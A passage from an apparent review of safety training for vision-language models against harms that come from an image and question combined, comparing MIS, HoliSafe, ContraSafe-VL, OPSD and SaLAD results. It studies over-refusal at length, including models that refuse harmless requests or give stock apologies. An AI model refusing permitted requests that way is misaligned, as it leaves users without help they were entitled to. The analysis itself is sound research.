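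Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026), in *VLSU*, point out that safety tests often assess images and text separately, which misses harm that comes from the combination. A hypothetical example shows why a model can't solve the problem that way either. Suppose a picture shows either a dog or a toddler, and the user asks "Can he have some chocolate?" or "Can he have this dog chew?" Chocolate is dangerous for the dog and the chew is dangerous for the toddler, while the other two combinations are fine. If a model scored harm by adding a number $a$ for the picture to a number $b$ for the question, the two dangerous combinations would have the same total as the two harmless ones:

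$$[a_{\text{dog}} + b_{\text{choc}}] + [a_{\text{toddler}} + b_{\text{chew}}] = [a_{\text{toddler}} + b_{\text{choc}}] + [a_{\text{dog}} + b_{\text{chew}}].$$

No threshold could then separate the two dangerous combinations from the two harmless ones. The model has to interpret each question together with its image, and several teams have designed training for this.

### Written reasoning about two pictures

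Ding and colleagues built MIS, a dataset in which every safety example has two pictures and an instruction that connects them. In one example, a camera and a bedroom together imply secret filming. Language models extracted dangerous themes from existing benchmarks, wrote requests involving two objects, and replaced the objects' names with phrases such as "the item in the image". An image generator produced the pictures of the objects. Human reviewers and GPT-4o sorted the results. About 4,000 examples whose wording still showed harmful intent became training data, and 2,185 with neutral wording became the main test. The test includes a "hard" set of 510 examples in which neither picture contains anything dangerous.

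The team generated the target answers by prompting InternVL2.5-78B to describe the pictures, reason about the request's consequences, and then give a safe response. It then used ordinary supervised learning to train on these answers and 500 general examples. For comparison, the team also trained models on text-only safety data, on VLGuard with its original refusals, and on VLGuard with new answers that contain reasoning.

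MSSBench is the most direct test of joint judgement because it has a harmless and a dangerous version of each instruction. The table gives the share of appropriate responses to each version, with the average of the two in the last column.

| Model and safety data | FigStep ASR | MSSBench, harmless | MSSBench, dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 58.53% | 99.23% | 4.98% | 52.1% |
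| with text only | 18.80% | 99.61% | 3.83% | 51.7% |
| with VLGuard, post-hoc | 0% | 64.37% | 62.07% | 63.2% |
| with VLGuard and reasoning | 0.20% | 91.19% | 22.99% | 57.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, none | 38.80% | 99.67% | 3.00% | 51.3% |
| with text only | 30.60% | 99.33% | 1.00% | 50.2% |
| with VLGuard, post-hoc | 0% | 63.33% | 60.33% | 61.8% |
| with VLGuard and reasoning | 0.60% | 88.33% | 35.44% | 61.9% |
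| with MIS | 0.60% | 87.67% | 40.00% | 63.8% |

(Qwen2-VL's original FigStep figure is probably a copying error. It is identical to the model's score on MMStar, and 58.53% isn't a possible share of 500 questions.)

A model that ignores the picture treats both versions of an instruction alike, so it gets one right and one wrong and averages 50%. The original models and those trained on text score barely above that. Training on MIS raised InternVL2.5 to 63.8%, but training on VLGuard's plain refusals raised it nearly as much, to 61.8%. The two trained models differed mainly in their mistakes, as the one trained on plain refusals refused more than a third of the harmless requests, while the one trained on MIS missed more of the dangerous ones. Many developers would prefer the MIS model's mistakes, since most requests to a public assistant are harmless, but neither model is good at telling harmless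 requests from dangerous ones.

On SIUO, another test of combined harms, training on MIS raised InternVL2.5's share of safe responses from 24.85% to 71.26%. Text-only training lowered it to 20.61%, while training on VLGuard with reasoning added to its answers raised it to 64.23%. Single pictures were therefore enough for most of the improvement when the answers included reasoning. The other seven points could come from MIS's paired pictures or from the different harms it covers.

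The results on the team's own test look much stronger. On the hard set, the ASR fell from 84.51% to 0.20% for InternVL2.5-8B and from 89.41% to 1.76% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Two other open models, MiniCPM-V 2.6 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, also fell below 2%. Without this training, GPT-4o had an ASR of 65.29% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 39.41%. However, every request in the test and every safety example in the training data is harmful, so a model that warned the user about any two pictures would score just as well. Testing on harmless pairs, such as a camera and a garden with a request for photography tips, would show whether the trained models respond to the combination.

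Ding and colleagues' claim that MIS preserves general ability "without any trade-offs" holds for their five general benchmarks but not for MSSBench. InternVL2.5's average on the five benchmarks rose from 60.47% to 61.30%, and was 60.53% when they left out the 500 general examples. On MSSBench, the model mishandled about one harmless situation in 300 before training and about one in eight afterwards.

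### A picture classifier inside the model

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HoliSafe*, also argue that earlier training data overlooks harm from seemingly harmless pairs. (This is a different team from the Lee and colleagues who merged model weights.) Their dataset labels the picture, the text and the combination separately. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), which uses the dataset to train its own detectors, lists the categories that result:

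| Picture | Text | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The potted plant belongs in the second row, but no row fits the article about domestic violence, because the scheme treats any combination that includes an unsafe picture as unsafe. A model trained on these labels could therefore learn to refuse harmless questions about alarming pictures, and the dataset's own tests wouldn't detect the problem.

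The HoliSafe team added a small network called a visual guard module to LLaVA-1.5, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), the module sorts image content into 20 safety categories while the model writes its answer. The training data has 10,215 safety examples and about 10,000 ordinary ones from LLaVA-1.5. The usual language loss trains the model's answers, and at the same time a classification loss penalises the guard for choosing the wrong category. The team trained the image encoder, projector, guard and LoRA matrices together, so the classification loss can also improve how the rest of the model represents dangerous objects.

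However, the classification label describes only the picture. For the plant on the air conditioner, the correct label is "safe", so the guard gives no warning. The model can learn about such combinations only from the language loss and the written answers. The guard is fairly accurate, classifying 89% to 90% of 4,031 test pictures correctly across the six trained models.

The team varied the amount of ordinary training data for the 7B LLaVA model and scored its responses by checking for refusal phrases. The attack success rate (ASR) is averaged across the types of unsafe request.

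| Ordinary examples | Average ASR | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 14.1% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| 15,000 | 19.2% | 0.1% |

They chose 10,000 as the best balance. By these figures, though, the ordinary data raised the ASR by five points and prevented refusals of fewer than one in a hundred harmless requests. The benefit may be larger in practice, because the harmless requests in this test all come with harmless pictures, which rarely provoke refusals. A test that paired harmless requests with alarming pictures would better show how much ordinary data the model needs.

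Utility changed little on average. Across MMMU, VizWiz, MMStar and POPE, the 7B LLaVA model's average score went from 52.3 to 52.4 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 67.9 to 66.7. Some individual scores fell further, such as the 27B Gemma model's MMMU score, which dropped from 52.6 to 47.7.

The team instructs its judge models to count only a clear refusal as safe when the combination of image and question is unsafe. A model that admired the plant and then advised moving the pot could therefore fail, although most people would find that response more useful than "I can't help with that".

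### Changing the picture and keeping the question

HoliSafe's labels classify each request separately. Wu and colleagues instead train on the 10,115 pairs described earlier, in which the question stays the same and whether it is harmful depends on the picture. They had Qwen3-VL-235B write candidate questions and discard those that already looked risky without the picture. They then used an image editor to change the picture and try to switch the request between safe and unsafe. Three judge models voted on each version, and the team kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe result.

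They checked how much the images mattered by having a model rate the safety of requests from 1 to 5, with and without the image. In their paired data, the average was 3.84 for the text alone, 4.26 with the harmless image and 2.51 with the harmful one. In SPA-VL, adding the image changed the average by only 0.16. This suggests that a model could learn much of what it learns from SPA-VL from the text alone, although images that raise some scores and lower others could cancel out in the average.

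Training has two stages. The model first learns by imitation from 20,000 preferred responses. It then trains on the whole dataset with the DPO loss, which compares two responses to one request, and a second loss called CoPO, which compares one response under two pictures:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoPO}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = r_\theta(y \mid q, m) - r_\theta(y \mid q, m').$$

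Here $q$ is the question, $y$ is the preferred response for picture $m$, and $m'$ is the contrasting picture. As in DPO, $r_\theta$ is the logarithm of how much more likely training has made the response. If $y$ is a refusal and the model just becomes more likely to refuse everything, $r_\theta$ rises by about the same amount for both pictures, so the difference $\Delta$ stays near zero and the loss near 0.69. The wording term $w(x)$ from the earlier sketch of refusal largely cancels too, so the model can reduce this loss only by responding differently to the two pictures.

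The table compares this method with preference training on SPA-VL. Both start from the model that completed the imitation stage. Each cell gives the average safety score on eight tests, followed by the average on three general benchmarks.

| Model | Original | After imitation | Then SPA-VL | Then ContraSafe-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.49 / 46.92 | 87.14 / 46.65 | 93.77 / 45.70 | 96.89 / 45.96 |
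| InternVL3.5-8B | 80.84 / 56.82 | 88.98 / 55.54 | 94.58 / 54.92 | 96.93 / 57.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.03 / 66.27 | 90.52 / 64.57 | 95.27 / 62.27 | 96.35 / 65.72 |

Training on ContraSafe-VL gave all three models their highest average safety, 0.8 to 1.4 points above the best of four other preference datasets. The margin is small partly because the models trained on the other datasets had first been trained on ContraSafe-VL's responses. For Qwen3-VL, the advantage is clearer in utility, which fell by about half a point with ContraSafe-VL and four points with SPA-VL.

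The safety scores are less informative about combined harms than they appear. On SIUO, the judge used for ContraSafe-VL rated 90% to 98% of the original models' responses harmless. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o rated only about 25% of InternVL2.5's responses safe on the same benchmark. The models differ, but a gap that large suggests that the ContraSafe-VL judge often rates a response harmless even when it lacks a needed warning. VLSBench, which puts the harmful intent only in the picture, left more room for improvement. Qwen2-VL's score on it rose from 80.05% to 96.52%, compared with 92.37% for the best competing dataset.

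There is better evidence for the method from a test in which the team replaced each contrasting picture with a random crop of the preferred one. The balance between safety and over-refusal got worse. A crop removes information without necessarily changing what the request means, so training seems to work better when the contrasting picture changes that meaning. Over-refusal also varied with the amount of data. On Qwen2-VL, it was 4.06% with 1,000 examples, peaked at 8.86% with 20,000, and was lower again with the full dataset. Training on 20,000 examples gave nearly all the safety of the full dataset but noticeably more needless refusals.

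### A teacher with a written note about the request

The methods described so far all give the model finished responses to learn from. In *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (Deng, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its own response, and a frozen copy of the same model, the teacher, corrects it word by word. The teacher also sees a short note about what the picture and question mean together, which the model in training, the student, never sees.

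The quality of the notes proved critical. The team first gave Qwen3-VL-4B notes from an existing dataset, without any training. Many of these notes contained guesses about hidden motives or worst-case readings of ambiguous requests. The team then used models to write new notes in stages. The models listed what was visible in the picture and the literal request in the text, combined the two, and checked the result against the original request. The new notes record remaining uncertainties and plausible innocent explanations, but contain no verdict, refusal instruction or ready-made answer.

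GPT-5.6 Sol scored each response from −3 to 3 for safety and from 0 to 3 for helpfulness. A response counted as a joint success if it scored 3 for safety and at least 2 for helpfulness.

| Note given to the untrained model | Joint success | Refusal in the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Existing note | 11.7% | 45.0% |
| New note | 41.7% | 12.1% |
| New note from a different request | 23.3% | 17.1% |

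The success figures and average scores are all multiples of one-sixtieth, so they probably come from 60 of the 300 test requests. Even so, it is clear that speculative notes made the model refuse far more often and that the new notes helped only when they belonged to the request.

The training method is called on-policy self-distillation, or OPSD. For each of 1,447 requests, the student sees the picture $v$ and the question $x$ and writes one response $y$ of $L$ tokens. The teacher doesn't write a response of its own. It reads the student's, along with the note $z$, and at every position gives its probabilities for the next token. The loss is the average gap between the two sets of probabilities:

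$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPSD}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \,\Vert\, p_t), \qquad q_t = \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid v,x,z,y_{<t}), \quad p_t = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid v,x,y_{<t}).$$

To save memory and time, the calculation keeps the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups the rest together. Training updates only the student's LoRA matrices.

Suppose the student has written "The plant looks good there" and assigns a probability of 0.9 to a full stop and 0.1 to the word "but". The teacher, which has a note that the pot stands loose on a machine, assigns 0.4 to the full stop and 0.6 to "but". That position adds about 0.75 to the sum, and training makes "but" more likely where a warning would fit. A refusal example would instead teach the student to begin with an apology and leave out the helpful part of the answer.

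Each regular training step combines eight of these requests with two ordinary examples drawn from 2,500 dialogues. On the ordinary examples, the student learns from existing answers. After training, developers discard the teacher and the notes, so the finished model needs no extra step to answer a user.

### OPSD's results and the role of ordinary examples

The table shows joint success on five groups of tests. The last column uses the team's aggregate capability score, which combines MMStar with MME-RealWorld, a test of detailed real-world pictures.

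| Qwen3-VL-4B | SIUO and HoliSafe | BeaverTails-V | MSSBench | MOSSBench | MM-SafetyBench | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.9% | 31.0% | 39.0% | 29.3% | 30.3% | 53.3 |
| VLGuard | 40.8% | 8.5% | 32.5% | 8.0% | 0.3% | 39.8 |
| SPA-VL | 50.3% | 44.0% | 35.5% | 36.3% | 32.3% | 50.0 |
| OPSD | 53.5% | 49.0% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 34.1% | 54.5 |
| OPSD, notes from other requests | 43.6% | 40.5% | 35.5% | 31.0% | 31.8% | 51.9 |
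| OPSD, no ordinary examples | 50.0% | 49.7% | 37.0% | 36.6% | 34.8% | 46.1 |

OPSD scored highest in every group among the methods the team compared, though it only matched the original model on MSSBench and beat SPA-VL on MOSSBench by about two responses out of 300. With mismatched notes, its score on SIUO and HoliSafe fell back to the original model's level, which shows that the content of the notes matters.

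A bare refusal scores low on helpfulness, so it fails the joint measure even when it is safe. VLGuard's near-zero score on MM-SafetyBench therefore doesn't mean that the model gave harmful answers. These percentages also can't replace an ASR, because they don't separate OPSD's harmful failures from its merely unhelpful ones.

The MSSBench result is the weakest part of the case for OPSD. That benchmark changes the picture while keeping the instruction the same, so the result should have improved if training had taught the model to judge the two together in general. A repeat on a LLaVA model is somewhat more encouraging, with joint success rising from 40.0% to 44.0% on MSSBench and from 40.9% to 44.1% on SIUO and HoliSafe.

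Removing the ordinary examples lowered the capability score from 54.5 to 46.1, well below the original model's 53.3. Joint success changed by no more than 3.5 points in any group, so the safety tests alone would have given almost no sign of this loss. The LLaVA model's capability score also fell, from 33.6 to 27.3. So the notes and the teacher account for most of the gain in safety and helpfulness, while the ordinary examples protect visual skills.

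The ablation doesn't show that OPSD improves general ability, and Deng and colleagues themselves describe the result as preserving it. The aggregate values fit a weighting of two-thirds MMStar and one-third MME-RealWorld, not a simple average. With OPSD, the MMStar score fell from 64.0 to 62.3 and the MME-RealWorld score rose from 32.0 to 39.0. The model trained with mismatched notes scored 39.6 on MME-RealWorld, so the gain there probably came from the ordinary examples rather than from better judgement. Training a model on the 2,500 dialogues alone would test this.

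It is unclear why the skills declined without ordinary data when MIS training preserved accuracy without any. Perhaps a model trained only on sensitive requests starts to hedge on MMStar questions, which should be answered with an option letter. Counting the responses that contain no readable answer would test this.

OPSD also took less time to train: 8.05 hours on one GPU, compared with 40.88 for a reinforcement learning method that needs eight responses to each request. The 8.05 hours do not include writing and checking the notes.

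### Three safety datasets on everyday risks

Lou and colleagues tested whether existing safety data helps with ordinary accidents. Their benchmark, SaLAD, has 2,013 real photographs with questions about topics such as food, travel, sport and housework. The combination of photograph and question is dangerous in 1,070 cases and harmless in 943. In one dangerous case, a cyclist shows their gear for a 60-kilometre ride, which doesn't include a helmet, and asks for suggestions.

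The scoring differs sharply from that of most safety benchmarks. In a dangerous case, the model must identify the specific risk and explain it, and refusing without an explanation counts as wrong. In a harmless case, both refusals and excessive warnings count as wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since superseded, did best of the 18 models tested but gave an adequate warning in only 57.2% of dangerous cases.

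The team trained three open models on VLGuard, MIS or SPA-VL and tested them on 400 cases, half harmless and half dangerous. They also tried instructing models to refuse unsafe questions and explain why, and tested the original models without the picture. Each cell gives the share of correct responses to harmless cases, then to dangerous ones.

| Training or change | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B-MPO |
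|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% / 32.0% | 100% / 33.0% | 97.5% / 28.5% |
| VLGuard | 54.5% / 29.5% | 94.5% / 43.5% | 95.5% / 19.0% |
| MIS | 94.5% / 24.5% | 100% / 39.0% | 99.5% / 37.0% |
| SPA-VL | 100% / 41.0% | 100% / 35.0% | 99.0% / 42.5% |
| Instruction only | 67.0% / 24.5% | 100% / 41.5% | 97.0% / 46.0% |
| Picture removed | 99.0% / 24.5% | 98.5% / 23.5% | 98.5% / 22.0% |

VLGuard had the least consistent effect. It made Llama mishandle 91 of the 200 harmless cases, up from 12, and still lowered its score on the dangerous ones. InternVL also warned of fewer dangers, while Qwen2.5-VL warned of more but mishandled 11 more harmless cases. Many of the failures were stock apologies, which count as wrong under this scoring whether the case is harmless or dangerous.

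MIS training caused no over-refusal in any of the three models. It improved the warnings from Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL but made Llama's worse. According to Lou and colleagues, models trained on MIS avoided outright refusals but often failed to identify the actual risk. This is consistent with the MIS data, which covers crimes, violence and similar harms and is unlikely to mention hazards such as a missing helmet.

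Only SPA-VL improved or maintained scores on both halves of the test for every model. The team calls its gains marginal, which fits Qwen2.5-VL, where it added four correct warnings in 200 cases, but not Llama or InternVL, which gained 9 and 14 points. SPA-VL's long, cautious responses suit a test that rewards warnings, and the models trained on its preference pairs also saw about 30,000 examples, several times as many as the other datasets provide. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with Tulu-2, SPA-VL greatly increased refusals of dangerous-sounding text, but SaLAD's harmless questions are mostly mundane and may not trigger that problem.

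Differences of a few points in this table mean little. With 200 dangerous cases, each score has a margin of error of about six or seven points, and the team reports one training run per model and dataset. The training was light, with one pass through the data and LoRA at rank 8, so heavier training might have produced larger improvements and more refusals.

The bottom rows show that without the picture, the models still gave an adequate warning in 22% to 24.5% of dangerous cases, presumably by adding general cautions that happened to fit. Much of the original scores may therefore not reflect any understanding of the photograph. The simple instruction did better than all three datasets on InternVL and nearly matched the best of them on Qwen2.5-VL, but it made Llama refuse many harmless requests.

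The models may already know most of the relevant safety facts. When the team presented the rules as plain statements, such as that people should not eat expired food, the models they tested recognised them as true more than 80% of the time. This probably overstates their knowledge, because every statement was true and "true" was always the first option. The models also had to give a valid explanation, but including a fair number of false statements would have made the test much more convincing.
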